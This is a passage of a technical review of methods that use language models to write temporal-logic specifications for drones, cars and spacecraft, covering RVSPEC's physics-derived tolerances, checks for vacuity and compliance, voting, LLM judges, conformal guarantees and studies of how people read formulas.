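RVSPEC first lists what could affect the vehicle's motion. The list covers internal factors in the vehicle and its software, such as mass, sensor noise and response delay, and external factors in the surroundings, such as wind, temperature and magnetic disturbance. A script collects candidates from the manuals and source code, the researchers add keywords from published studies of weather and sensors, and a person makes the final selection. One author spent 13 hours on this for four software packages: ArduPilot, PX4, the driving system openpilot and cFS, NASA's flight software for spacecraft. All 56 of PGFuzz's formulas had taken 13.4 hours to write, so RVSPEC saves labour only through the number of formulas it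 can then produce. Someone also has to repeat the selection after a major change to the software.

Each factor needs a realistic range. The team took the ranges for sensor noise from datasheets and for weather from climate records. Trying every combination would take too many flights, so RVSPEC uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal intervals and draws one value from each interval. With five intervals each for wind speed (0 to 10) and GPS noise (0 to 20), RVSPEC makes five test flights instead of 25 and still covers both ranges from end to end.

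The simulated vehicle then flies a standard mission under each set of conditions. The mission for landing is to take off, hover and land. RVSPEC splits the flight log into these phases and computes statistics for each, such as the mean and standard deviation of vertical speed.

RVSPEC trains a model on these figures to predict how far the vehicle will deviate under given conditions. The team compared seven kinds of model and chose a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicts both a value and a range, for example from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. RVSPEC stores the results as a graph in which each arrow from a factor to a physical quantity has a weight. For the deviation in landing speed, wind speed has a weight of 0.194 and GPS noise 0.007. The weights measure how useful each factor is to the model, not the size of its effect in metres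 per second.

The language model is used only in the last stage. One agent turns a passage of the manual into a plain sentence with a condition and a required result. For example, when the vehicle is in landing mode below 10 metres, its vertical speed must equal the `LAND_SPEED` setting. Where documentation is missing, the agent uses comments in the source code. Another agent combines this sentence with the graph to write the formula, and adds a fitted tolerance if it determines that one is needed. In a trial on 200 formulas per model, Claude Sonnet 4 was accurate on 82 percent, GPT-4o on 78.5 percent and GPT-4.1 on 66 percent. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) for everything else.

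In ArduPilot's own simulator, the fitted model explained only about 60 percent of the variation in a typical quantity (median R² of 0.60). It did worse in Gazebo, a simulator with more complicated physics. The percentile range also excludes 5 percent of normal behaviour by design. RVSPEC trains on statistics for whole phases, but a formula has to hold at every moment. A drone can keep to its average deviation over a landing and still exceed it for a second during a gust.

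### The revised landing rule

With simpler names for the fitted functions, RVSPEC's version of the landing rule is

`G(Mode = LAND ∧ ALT ≥ 10 + margin(x) → |Speed_vertical − WPNAV_SPEED_DN| ≤ tolerance(x))`

`G(Mode = LAND ∧ ALT < 10 → |Speed_vertical − LAND_SPEED| ≤ tolerance(x))`

Here `x` stands for the current conditions, such as wind speed and GPS noise. The speed may now differ from its setting by a tolerance that depends on these conditions, and the upper rule stops applying slightly above 10 metres to give the drone room to slow down. In an hour of testing, false alarms fell from 288 to 2.

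If the margin is one metre, the revision leaves a gap between 10 and 11 metres, where neither formula restricts the speed. A drone could hover at 10.5 metres until its battery ran out and satisfy both, though it would immediately violate the original upper formula. A third formula could close the gap by requiring a speed between the slow and fast settings in this band. Zhang and colleagues print the upper formula without the margin on their poster. That also closes the gap, but then the tolerance alone has to cover the whole deceleration.

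The size of the tolerance matters more. Suppose the slow speed is 0.5 m/s. A drone standing on the ground in landing mode has a descent speed of zero, which differs from the slow speed by 0.5 m/s. The same difference occurs when a drone begins to land from a hover at 5 metres. Users who tried this in simulation reported in the forum thread *Land Speed when never flying above LAND_ALT_LOW* that the slow speed applies from the start. A tolerance below 0.5 m/s therefore makes the lower formula false on ordinary landings. With a tolerance of 0.5 m/s or more, the formula accepts a drone that never slows down and reaches the ground at 1.0 m/s.

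Zhang and colleagues plot a deviation in landing speed that ranges from 0.46 to 0.52 as wind and GPS noise vary. The axis has no unit, and the plotted deviation may not be the tolerance in the formula. If it is, and the unit is metres per second, the revised rule sometimes permits the behaviour it was meant to forbid.

A time limit would avoid this choice, as in PGFuzz's braking rule. For example:

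`G(rise(Mode = LAND ∧ ALT < 10) → F_[0,3] |Speed_vertical − LAND_SPEED| ≤ 0.1)`

The drone now has three seconds to reach the slow speed, whether it arrives from above or starts from a hover. If it stays at 1.0 m/s, it violates the formula. Both numbers are invented. The formula would still be satisfied if the drone sped up again later, so a second formula would have to rule that out. But this one distinguishes a slow response from no response, which a wider speed tolerance cannot do.

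Flight data does not settle every question about the rule either. In the current manual, ArduPilot has renamed the settings and made the 10-metre threshold adjustable. The drone measures the threshold from the ground if it has a rangefinder or terrain data, and otherwise from its take-off point. If a drone without either lands on a hillside 30 metres above its take-off point, its measured height never drops to 10 metres, so it touches down at the fast speed. The formulas report a fault if `ALT` means height above the ground, but not if it means height above the take-off point. The software is behaving as the manual describes, and only the people responsible for the drone can decide whether that behaviour is good enough.

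### How accurate the generated formulas are

RVSPEC generated 11,216 formulas for the four packages, most of them for ArduPilot and PX4. The team randomly sampled 488, and one author graded each by hand.

| Software | Formulas graded | Well-formed | Faithful to the text | Consistent with real behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | 200 | 100% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| PX4 | 200 | 100% | 90.5% | 81.5% |
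| openpilot | 44 | 100% | 88.6% | 75.0% |
| cFS | 44 | 100% | 88.6% | 77.3% |
| All | 488 | 100% | 90.4% | 80.7% |

For comparison, the team generated formulas directly from the same documentation, without the graph or the two agents. Only 51.6 percent of these were consistent with real behaviour.

The grader was an author of the tool, and nobody else checked the grades. The last column requires a good deal of judgement, because the grader had to decide whether a real vehicle would behave as the formula requires, and did so by reviewing the formula rather than by flying. Someone who has spent months on tolerances might easily grade a formula more generously for containing one. The result would have been much stronger if a second expert had also graded the formulas without knowing which came from RVSPEC.

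The comparison with the baseline is also hard to interpret. RVSPEC got 394 formulas right and the baseline 252, a difference of 142. The team separately counted the formulas in the sample that the graph could improve and also got 142. If the baseline was an independent run, the two agents contributed nothing overall and the physics accounted for the whole gain. Alternatively, the baseline score may have come from marking those 142 formulas as failures, in which case it would not measure how well a model does on its own.

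Half of the 94 formulas that failed were already unfaithful to the text, assuming the grader passed no unfaithful formulas on behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe the faults in 38 formulas. Some omit conditions, and one requires a drone to be armed and not armed at once. Others use a tolerance meant for a different quantity. For example, one formula parses but compares degrees with metres per second, because it limits the difference between two pitch angles with the function fitted for vertical speed.

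### Which false alarms disappeared

The team also ran PGFuzz for an hour with its original formulas and with RVSPEC's. RVSPEC's formulas reduced false alarms from 4,790 to 964, or by 80 percent, but the improvement varied widely among the 14 rules.

| Rule | PGFuzz's formula | RVSPEC's formula |
|---|---|---|
| PX4: climb at the set speed during take-off | 1,382 | 78 |
| ArduPilot: hold altitude while the throttle is centred | 882 | 1 |
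| ArduPilot: stop in brake mode within the time limit | 528 | 249 |
| PX4: hold position, heading and altitude | 402 | 239 |
| ArduPilot: landing speeds (two rules) | 288 | 2 |
| ArduPilot: roll at 400 degrees per second during a flip | 63 | 63 |
| All 14 rules | 4,790 | 964 |

The first two rows account for 57 percent of the reduction. Both rules required a measured value to equal a fixed one, and almost any tolerance would have helped. The team did not test a simple alternative, such as allowing 10 percent either way in every formula, so it is unknown how much of the gain required the graph and the random forest.

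About half of the remaining alarms (488 of 964) came from tolerances that were still too tight in extreme conditions. In one case, the formula allowed a yaw deviation of 0.008, but severe weather produced 0.012. Another 247 came from formulas that applied too broadly. For example, return-to-launch mode includes both the flight home and the landing, so a formula that describes only one of these phases but applies throughout the mode raises an alarm during the other. The formula has to specify the phase, because changing the tolerance can't fix this.

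The other 229 alarms occurred because the data was recorded too infrequently. During one take-off, the recorded altitude jumped from 0.01 to 4.08 between two consecutive readings. The drone had climbed normally, but the trace did not contain the states in between.

### Cars and spacecraft

Zhang and colleagues found that 12 of 14 formulas earlier researchers had written for self-driving cars were physically unrealistic. One requires the time until a collision with another vehicle to exceed a fixed stopping time. In simulation, the stopping time ranged from 0.71 to 3.88 seconds, with a mean of 2.00. It depended mainly on tyre and road friction, the brakes, the car's mass and air resistance. RVSPEC replaced the fixed stopping time with a function of these factors, and false alarms fell from 490 to 226 in an hour.

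This is the most convincing use of measured physics in the study, because the function can make the rule stricter as well as looser, while the revised landing formulas can only loosen the originals. With a fixed limit of two seconds, the formula would raise needless alarms for a light car on a dry road and miss a heavy car on a slippery road that needs almost four seconds.

In the spacecraft case, a small satellite called STF-1 has to determine the direction of the Sun. When the Sun is outside the view of its precise sensor, it uses six coarse ones instead. No manual describes this mode, so RVSPEC took the rule from comments in the source code. The formula required the direction computed from the coarse sensors to equal the true direction. But sunlight reflected by the Earth disturbs these sensors, and the simulated error averaged 6.37 degrees and reached 46.73 degrees. After RVSPEC added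 a tolerance that depends on the satellite's position, false alarms fell from 2,372 to 1,353.

An error of 47 degrees may be unacceptable even if it is normal for these sensors. A flat solar panel pointed that far from the Sun receives about 31 percent less light. Whether the satellite can operate with that loss depends on its batteries and how long the error lasts.

### Whether the looser formulas still catch bugs

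Adding tolerances always reduces alarms, even if it makes a formula too weak to detect real bugs. The team therefore checked whether RVSPEC's formulas would still detect the 156 bugs that PGFuzz had found, and reported that the formulas detected all of them. The team attributed this to the severity of the bugs, which made the vehicles behave very differently from what the rules require.

The test is less demanding than it appears, because PGFuzz detected most of the 156 bugs with a rule that no tolerance for speed or altitude affects. Kim and colleagues list 90 of them as crashes of the control software, which PGFuzz detected by checking that the vehicle kept sending a regular "heartbeat" message. Another 17 are in Paparazzi, a control program that is not among RVSPEC's four packages, and the study doesn't explain how the new formulas covered them. Of the rest, about 40 involve rules on holding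 or reaching a position or altitude, where a tolerance could hide a fault. None of the 156 came from a landing rule, so the test doesn't cover the study's main example.

In one attack, Kim and colleagues altered several settings so that ArduPilot miscalculated its altitude after a flip. The drone calculated that it was still high up, kept its fast descent speed and hit the ground at 12.86 m/s. The revised landing rule, though looser, still detects this fault easily if the tester uses the true altitude. Neither version of the rule detects it from the altitude that the drone reports, because by that figure the drone is above 10 metres and descending as it should.

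Testing on the 156 known bugs cannot show whether the new formulas would detect a small error, such as a drone landing at 1.0 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. Researchers could test this by inserting progressively smaller errors into the control software, as others did with smart contracts, and recording the error size at which each formula stops detecting them.

Learning tolerances from the system under test is also circular, like deriving properties from a contract's code. If a programming error makes ArduPilot need four metres to slow down instead of one, RVSPEC measures four metres and sets the margin to match. PGFuzz's 12.7-second braking limit has the same weakness, since slower braking would have produced a longer limit. The car rule fails more safely, because if faulty braking lengthens the measured stopping time, the rule requires a larger distance from other vehicles.

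The risk is greatest after an update. Zhang and colleagues recommend recomputing the graph's weights for each new version of the software, but a new version also brings new bugs. A tester could instead check the new version against the old tolerances first and have an engineer review every violation. The new tolerances would then include only the changes the engineer accepts as intended. An engineer could also set an upper limit for each tolerance in advance, based on what the vehicle can safely do.

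### How well simulation matches real flight

Zhang and colleagues considered deriving the tolerances mathematically with reachability analysis, which computes every state that a model of the drone could enter. This gives guaranteed bounds, but for landing they were so wide that a test based on them could miss faulty behaviour. Real flights would give the most realistic data, but they are slow and sometimes dangerous, and testers cannot control the air pressure outdoors. The team therefore used simulators, both to fit the tolerances and to count the false alarms. The drop in false alarms from 4,790 to 964 shows that the formulas fit the simulated vehicles, but they may fit real ones less well.

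To measure the difference, the team flew a small quadcopter, the Crazyflie 2.1+, ten times with fans blowing at up to 6.5 m/s. It took off and landed at a target speed of 1 m/s. They compared its vertical speed with that of a single flight simulated in PX4 and Gazebo. A correlation of 1 means that two speed curves rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Average correlation of vertical speed | Take-off | Landing |
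|---|---|---|
| Between real flights | 0.701 | 0.390 |
| Between real flights and the simulated one | 0.646 | 0.147 |

For take-off, the simulated flight resembled the real flights nearly as well as the real flights resembled each other, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.586). For landing, the simulated flight matched the real ones poorly, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0034). The landing rule therefore relies on simulation in the phase where the simulation was least realistic.

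These figures need some caution because they depend on a single simulated flight. Correlation also ignores the size of an error. A simulated drone that always descended 0.3 m/s too fast could correlate perfectly with the real curve, but a tolerance fitted to it would be wrong. Correlation can also be low when the simulation is accurate, because the curves are nearly flat during a steady descent and it mostly compares their noise. The real flights and the simulations agreed on the distance needed to slow down near 10 metres.

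Simulation is also good enough for finding large faults. Kim and colleagues used a real drone to reproduce all the violations that PGFuzz had found in simulation. A drone that loses control in the simulator will probably lose control outdoors, but checking a tolerance of a few tenths of a metre per second requires the simulator to match real flight much more closely.

RVSPEC can also fit its tolerances to logs of real flights, but the correlation between one real landing and another was only 0.390, so ten flights would not be enough to set a narrow tolerance. The formulas are also harder to use outside a simulator, because the tolerance depends on `x`, which includes conditions such as wind and GPS noise. In a simulation, the tester sets these conditions and so knows them. The Crazyflie team had to measure the wind with a separate instrument. To check the formulas during flight, a drone would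 have to measure or estimate such conditions itself, and an error in that estimate would make the rule too strong or too weak even though the formula stayed the same.

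## What automatic checks can and cannot catch

All the RVSPEC formulas that Zhang and colleagues graded were grammatical, but about a tenth did not match the documentation. A parser cannot detect such errors, because it checks only that operators have their operands and brackets are matched. If it also has a list of the system's variables and their units, it can reject invented names and the RVSPEC formula that compares a pitch angle with a speed. Tools such as PropertyGPT send the error messages from such checks back to the model for repair. Other automatic tests can find faults in formulas that parse.

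### Contradiction and vacuity

A satisfiability test determines whether any trace at all makes a formula true. It rejects `G(landing ∧ ¬landing)`, for example, because no trace does. One might expect it also to reject this formula, which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for RVSPEC:

`G(Mode = RETURN → (armed ∧ ¬armed))`

The formula requires the drone to be both armed and not armed whenever it is in return mode. It still passes because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a drone that never enters return mode satisfies it. The formula is equivalent to `G ¬(Mode = RETURN)`, which forbids the drone from ever entering return mode to fly home.

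To expose the fault, an engineer can add the condition that the trigger occurs at some point and run the test again:

`G(Mode = RETURN → (armed ∧ ¬armed)) ∧ F(Mode = RETURN)`

No trace satisfies this. A rule with a separate trigger and response is rarely meant to ban its own trigger, so a failure here nearly always indicates a mistake.

If a fuzzer used the faulty formula, it would raise an alarm on every flight home, and someone would soon notice. A model checker could hide the fault. If the engineer's simplified model of the drone left out return mode, nothing would ever trigger the property, so it would hold vacuously and the checker would report that it holds. The trigger test should therefore also search the system model for a trace in which the trigger occurs. This search also catches a misspelled mode name, which a purely logical test would treat like any other proposition.

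The opposite fault is a formula that no trace can violate, like the flip-mode example in RVSPEC's background section. A program can find this fault by negating the formula and testing whether any trace satisfies the negation. The table shows these tests applied to four faulty versions of the landing requirement.

| Formula | Fault | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| `G(rise(lost) → F_[0,30])` | F has no operand | parsing |
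| `G(rise(lost) → (landing ∧ ¬landing))` | forbids losing the link | trigger |
| `G(rise(lost) → F_[0,30] (landing ∨ ¬landing))` | always true | negation |
| `G(rise(lost) → F_[0,300] landing)` | wrong deadline | none |

Formulas can also contradict one another. Suppose a model writes ArduPilot's two landing rules with "10 metres or more" in one and "10 metres or less" in the other. Each formula passes every test alone, but at exactly 10 metres the drone would have to descend at two speeds at once. The program has to test all the formulas together, with the condition that the drone is landing at 10 metres, to find this contradiction.

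### Compliance with fixed rules

The wrong deadline in the last row creates no inconsistency, so a program can detect it only by comparing the formula with something else, such as a set of formal rules the operator already trusts. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) describes AutoSafeLTL, a tool built to make this comparison.

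The central test is language inclusion, which requires that the rules allow every trace the new formula allows. If the rule is `G ¬nofly`, the task formula `F goal` fails because it allows a counterexample, a flight that reaches the goal through the no-fly zone. `F goal ∧ G ¬nofly` passes.

AutoSafeLTL first has a language model translate the task into a formula, then uses another prompt to have it rename the propositions to match those in the rules, so that `go_straight_500m` becomes `straight_500m`. A program then converts the formula and the rules into automata and searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, AutoSafeLTL prompts the model to explain the violation and suggest a change, then prompts it again to rewrite the formula. The cycle repeats until the formula passes, for at most 25 rounds.

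The team tested the tool with GPT-4 on a single rule and 50 car navigation tasks that GPT wrote. Only one of the 50 initial translations complied with the rule, a violation rate of 98 percent. After the rewriting cycle the rate was 0 percent by design, since the tool outputs only formulas that have passed the check. A more informative result is that the tool produced a formula for only 36 of the 50 tasks, after six rounds on average. The team attributes the 14 failures to crashes and limits in the verification software and to tasks that no compliant formula could express. Without either the renaming or the explaining prompt, the tool produced a formula for only about 5 percent of tasks. The team judged that 88 percent of the output kept the meaning of the original instructions.

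A formula that contradicts itself always passes the inclusion test, because it allows no traces and so none that break a rule. The inclusion test therefore needs a satisfiability test beside it. A simpler way to guarantee compliance is to join the rules to the task formula with "and", then check only whether the combined formula can be satisfied.

Either way, the guarantee is only as good as the rules, which Li and colleagues assume to be correct. The rule in their experiment, with its propositions shortened to letters, was:

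`G((s ∨ r) → (r → s → l)) → G(k ∧ d)`

Here `s` and `k` mean driving straight for 500 metres and for one kilometre, `r` and `l` mean turning right and left, and `d` means arriving at the destination. The rule has nothing to do with collisions, speed or traffic lights. Under a literal reading, a car that never moves violates the rule, because the part before the last arrow is then always true and the part after it is false. The rule also isn't a safety property in the logical sense, because no finite run is enough to violate it.

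The paper takes one task through three rounds of rewriting and reports the resulting formula as compliant. That formula contains the clause `F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m`, which is true on every trace, so the original instruction to drive straight for 200 metres has no effect. The formula also allows the car to never drive or turn, which the rule forbids. The software may have analysed a different version, but the formula as printed does not comply.

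The guarantee also depends on the renaming, which a language model does without any proof that it is correct. If the model renamed `restricted_parking` as `nofly`, a formula that kept a drone out of a car park would be accepted as one that kept it out of the no-fly zone.

### Whether the vehicle can obey

A formula that forbids take-off complies with every no-fly rule, so an inclusion check cannot reveal that a formula is too strong. A planner can detect this by searching for a flight that satisfies the formula. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, March 2026) combines such a planner with automatic repair.

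Their system uses a small language model to translate everyday drone instructions into STL. The team trained the model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 20,000 sentence-formula pairs from the NL2TL data, with reasoning steps added by DeepSeek-V3.1. On 4,000 further pairs, 98.0 percent of its formulas matched the reference exactly, compared with 45.2 percent before training. The test sentences came from the same data set as the training sentences, so this result may not hold for the way drone operators speak.

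The planner turns the formula and the drone's speed and acceleration limits into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 1 or 0, depending on whether a part of the formula holds at a given second. A solver either finds a flight path or proves that none exists. If none exists, the solver isolates a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold, and a program traces them back to parts of the formula.

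For each part in conflict, the language model then chooses to relax either the time limit or the condition itself, for instance by enlarging the goal region. The solver computes the smallest change that resolves the conflict. The program excludes the rules on obstacles and no-fly zones from these choices, so the model cannot weaken them.

In the paper's example, a drone has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 20 seconds:

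`G_[0,T] ¬obstacle ∧ F_[0,20] goal`

The obstacle blocks the direct route, and the detour takes more than 20 seconds at the drone's top speed of 5 m/s. The model's output was to relax the time limit, and the system extended it to 30 seconds.

The paper describes only this one repair and does not report how often the model makes a sensible choice. The team also flew one outdoor mission, which needed no repair. A DJI Matrice 300 searched the three required areas within the 60-second limit and avoided all five no-fly zones.

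Protecting only obstacles and no-fly zones leaves out safety deadlines, such as the requirement to begin landing within 30 seconds of losing the link. The system has already extended another deadline. Unless someone marks this one as fixed, the system could make an impossible mission possible by allowing the drone 40 seconds. In the published procedure, nobody has to approve the change.

A weak formula is also easier for a planner to satisfy than a strong one. One instruction in the paper was to reach a goal and, "along the way", one of two intermediate targets. The generated formula (obstacle terms omitted here) was `(F target1 ∨ F target2) ∧ F goal`, which also allows the drone to visit the goal first. The planned path happened to visit a target first, so the plot looks correct. Enforcing the order would require something like `¬goal U (target1 ∨ target2)`. In the outdoor mission, "search"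 became `F_[0,60] area` for each of the three areas, which a drone can satisfy by briefly touching the edge of each one.

Even under the fixed rules, the drone could cut the corner of a no-fly zone without violating the formula. The simulated planner checks the drone's position once per second, and at 5 m/s the drone travels five metres between checks.

### Voting among formulas

When there are no formal rules to compare with, a program can compare several translations of the same sentence. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a robot planner, uses a model to explain and paraphrase each command 20 times. A fine-tuned CodeLlama model then writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. A program groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and picks one from the largest group.

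The paper illustrates this with the command "Once you've visited A, the following step requires you to visit B." One paraphrase turned it into an order to visit A and then B, which gave `F(A ∧ F B)`. The other paraphrases shown kept the condition and outvoted the incorrect one.

Voting raised accuracy from 88.4 to 98.0 percent on drone navigation commands and from 87.4 to 95.2 percent on commands for a robot arm. The team used a grammar to generate these commands from formulas and had GPT-4 reword them, so each command had one intended meaning, unlike many sentences in a manual.

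Wu and colleagues justify the method by noting that a model only needs to be right more than half the time. If each of 200 independent votes has a 60 percent chance of being correct, the majority is correct more than 99 percent of the time. The correct formula can also win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among different formulas.

The argument for voting has to hold for each sentence, not just on average. Suppose a model translates 90 sentences correctly 95 percent of the time, but gets another ten right only 20 percent of the time because it usually makes the same mistake. Its average accuracy is 87.5 percent. Voting raises this to about 90 percent, but gets the ten difficult sentences wrong nearly every time, with a large majority for the wrong translation.

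Such shared misreadings are likely because the votes are not independent: they come from models with the same training, given the same sentence. Paraphrasing changes the wording, but each paraphrase already reflects a model's interpretation of the sentence. If a model interprets the autopilot requirement as "upon" in 70 percent of attempts and "whenever" in the rest, voting selects "upon" and discards the split, which is evidence that the sentence is ambiguous.

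Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, measured how well agreement between repeated translations predicts correctness. They had GPT-5.2 translate each sentence into STL five times, with 20 solved examples in the prompt. The formula was wrong 77.8 percent of the time when the attempts disagreed and 37.5 percent of the time when all five agreed.

### A second model as judge

A judging model might catch errors that every attempt shares. It can compare the sentence with the formula directly or with a back-translation, which is a model's English translation of the formula. Wang and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a wrong formula as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

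| Evidence | STL | LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five translations | 0.655 | 0.606 |
| Judge compares formula and sentence | 0.630 | 0.651 |
| Judge compares back-translation and sentence | 0.634 | 0.693 |
| Average of three judging methods | 0.656 | 0.674 |
| Agreement and back-translation combined | 0.706 | 0.712 |

On STL, the judge did no better than simple agreement. Averaging several judging methods barely helped because they tended to miss the same errors. Agreement and back-translation complemented each other better. The combination reached 0.920 on a third language, for spatial instructions to robots, but the translator in that case was a different model, fine-tuned for the task.

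One error the judge caught is typical of those a judge detects well. The instruction called for an overlap lasting ten time units, starting at some point between times 12 and 17. The translator wrote `F_[12,17] G_[20,30] overlap`, which doesn't require the overlap to begin until 20 units after that point. The back-translation included "between 20 and 30", which the judge flagged as not matching the instruction.

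Another example of a caught error is less convincing. The sentence said that `prop_2` follows from `prop_1` and that "this scenario has to always hold" during the first 3 to 12 time units. GPT-5.2 wrote `G_[3,12](prop_1 → prop_2)`, which is at least as natural a reading as the reference formula, `G(prop_1 → G_[3,12] prop_2)`. The judge rejected GPT-5.2's formula, and the study counts the rejection as a success.

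NL2TL, the benchmark behind the STL and LTL scores, has many such cases. In 114 instances, the same sentence appears with conflicting reference formulas. Measured against these references, GPT-5.2 got 48 percent of the STL formulas wrong, while a much smaller model trained on the benchmark got only about 2 percent wrong. Much of the difference probably comes from the smaller model having learned the benchmark's conventions, which no judge could infer from the sentence. The scores may therefore understate how well a judge detects real misreadings.

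*Two Truths and A Lie?* found that off-the-shelf models missed most correctness defects when they reviewed requirements. In Tagliaferro and colleagues' pipeline, more than half of the translations counted as correct were approved only by the judge, so any leniency in its judgments raised the published accuracy. Back-translation can also miss errors when the same model translates in both directions, as GPT-5.2 did here. If the model misunderstands an operator, it may use it wrongly in the formula and then misdescribe it in English, so that the back-translation matches the original requirement even though the formula is wrong.

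### What a conformal guarantee promises

Agreement and judging give a formula a score, but they don't determine how high the score must be for the formula to be safe to accept. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that threshold from examples with known answers. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to guarantee a success rate that the user chooses in advance, such as 95 percent.

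Their system builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step it asks GPT-4o ten times for the next operator or proposition and uses the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. To set the threshold, the team ran 200 tasks with known formulas and recorded the lowest share that the correct symbol received at any step of each task, from GPT-4o or from a second model, DeepSeek v3. For a 95 percent target, they set the threshold so that this lowest share met it in at least 191 of the 200 tasks.

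A new task of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 201 tasks. The chance that its correct symbols all reach the threshold is therefore at least 191 in 201, or just over 95 percent. At each step, the system keeps every symbol above the threshold. If GPT-4o leaves more than one, the system keeps only those that DeepSeek also supports. If several still remain, the user chooses. If none remains, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

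| Target | Measured success | Tasks needing the user | Same, without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 36.5% |

Each success rate is an average over ten rounds of 20 test tasks, so the two small shortfalls could easily be due to chance. The main benefit of using DeepSeek was that the user was asked fewer questions.

The guarantee applies to the average over many tasks, not to any particular formula. In the team's set of 1,000 robot delivery tasks, 195 were hard. A system that got 50 of the hard tasks wrong and all the rest right would meet the 95 percent target, yet fail on about a quarter of the hard tasks. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, so if the thresholds were calibrated on delivery commands, the guarantee would not cover sentences from a flight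 manual.

Wang and colleagues use a related method to decide whether to accept or withhold a finished formula. Their guarantee with a limit of 10 percent means that, on average, at most 10 percent of all incoming sentences lead to a wrong formula that the system accepts. The error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. At that limit, the system accepted 34.7 percent of the STL translations, so as many as 29 percent of the accepted formulas could be wrong. On LTL, where GPT-5.2 made even more errors, the system could not meet the limit and withheld every formula.

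Both guarantees also count a formula as correct if it matches the reference, so they depend on how the person who wrote the references interpreted the tasks. One task in the set used by Sundarsingh and colleagues tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a package. The team treated the delivery and the avoidance as separate requirements, so the robot may start the delivery before it reaches street 4. They acknowledge that the sentence could also mean the delivery must come after the robot reaches street 4, but they counted that reading as wrong because they had not meant it. They note that the guarantee may fail for a user who interprets such sentences differently from the person who prepared the calibration tasks.

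## How people check a specification against what they meant

A program can compare a formula with another formula or with a model of a system, because these all have exact meanings, but no program or proof can establish that a formula matches what an engineer had in mind. A person has to judge that. If the engineer wrote the intention down exactly, the result would be a second formula, and someone would have to check that too.

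The text of a requirement doesn't determine which specification was meant either. Mendoza and colleagues call a specification plausible if at least one domain expert accepts it as a reading of the requirement. Their three experts found up to 20 plausible specifications for an autopilot requirement and up to 10 for one about robots in the nuclear industry, in addition to the 64 for one ventilator requirement. The other two sets in the study list only one for each requirement, but the team didn't ask the experts to look for more there. Even with a proof that a formula was one of the 64, a hospital wouldn't know whether it was the one its ventilator needs.

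Depending on the tool, the person checking a specification may see the whole formula, its parts beside the words they came from, a restatement in English, or example traces.

### Reading the formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people understand LTL. They began after two of them heard a roboticist give a short introduction to the logic, with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested students taking an applied logic course and researchers, mostly in formal methods, who had used LTL before. The questions used short formulas about a panel of three coloured lights or, in the last round, a locomotive.

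| Group | Formula into English, wrong | English into formula, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Someone who reviews a model's formula translates logic into English, which is easier than translating English into logic. The researchers still got about one answer in seven wrong when working from logic to English, on formulas much shorter than those for the spacecraft requirements.

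About half of the 57 students thought that `p U q` could be true if q never happened. A panel of experts made a similar slip when it approved the spacecraft formula with the unwanted "until". Other participants read `red → X X X red` as a rule for the whole trace, although without a G it covers only the first state. When the task was to write "the red light is on in exactly one state", two formal methods researchers and 15 students wrote formulas like this one:

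`F(red ∧ X G ¬red)`

The light can blink ten times and then stay off without violating the formula. Greenman and colleagues point out that a verification tool may not reveal such a mistake. If the same misunderstanding shaped both the system and the formula, the system satisfies the formula and the tool finds no counterexample.

A reviewer who reads a formula correctly must still work out everything it allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Participants each saw 30 boards from a game of capture the flag, every one with an STL formula that restricted the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. If not, they had to say whether some of those plans would lose or no plan could satisfy the formula.

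On average, participants correctly judged whether a specification was valid 45 percent of the time. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50 percent.

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed the blue team to lose, where errors are more dangerous. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

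This task was harder than comparing a formula with a sentence, and most participants were new to the logic. But an operator reviewing a landing rule must make a similar judgment about whether every flight the formula allows would be acceptable.

### Restating it in English

Siu and colleagues also showed some of the formulas in English, with one condition per line, and others as decision trees. Participants preferred the English version but were not significantly more accurate with it. A reader of the English version still has to imagine all the plans it allows, so unfamiliar symbols were evidently not the main problem.

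*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) is more encouraging. Participants with no training in logic used a guided interface to write temporal logic queries about an agent's behaviour, and they understood the results. But they were looking for examples of a behaviour and did not have to make sure a formula excluded every bad behaviour.

Other studies asked people to rate specifications. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated 70 pairs of code and specification from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written them. Such ratings show how convincing a specification looks, which is weak evidence of its quality. Expert reviewers once labeled a specification "strong" even though an empty list always satisfies it. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people rated structured English specifications that two language models had written from food-safety law, with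 two people reviewing each one. Reviewers rated three specifications implausible, but both reviewers agreed on only one of them.

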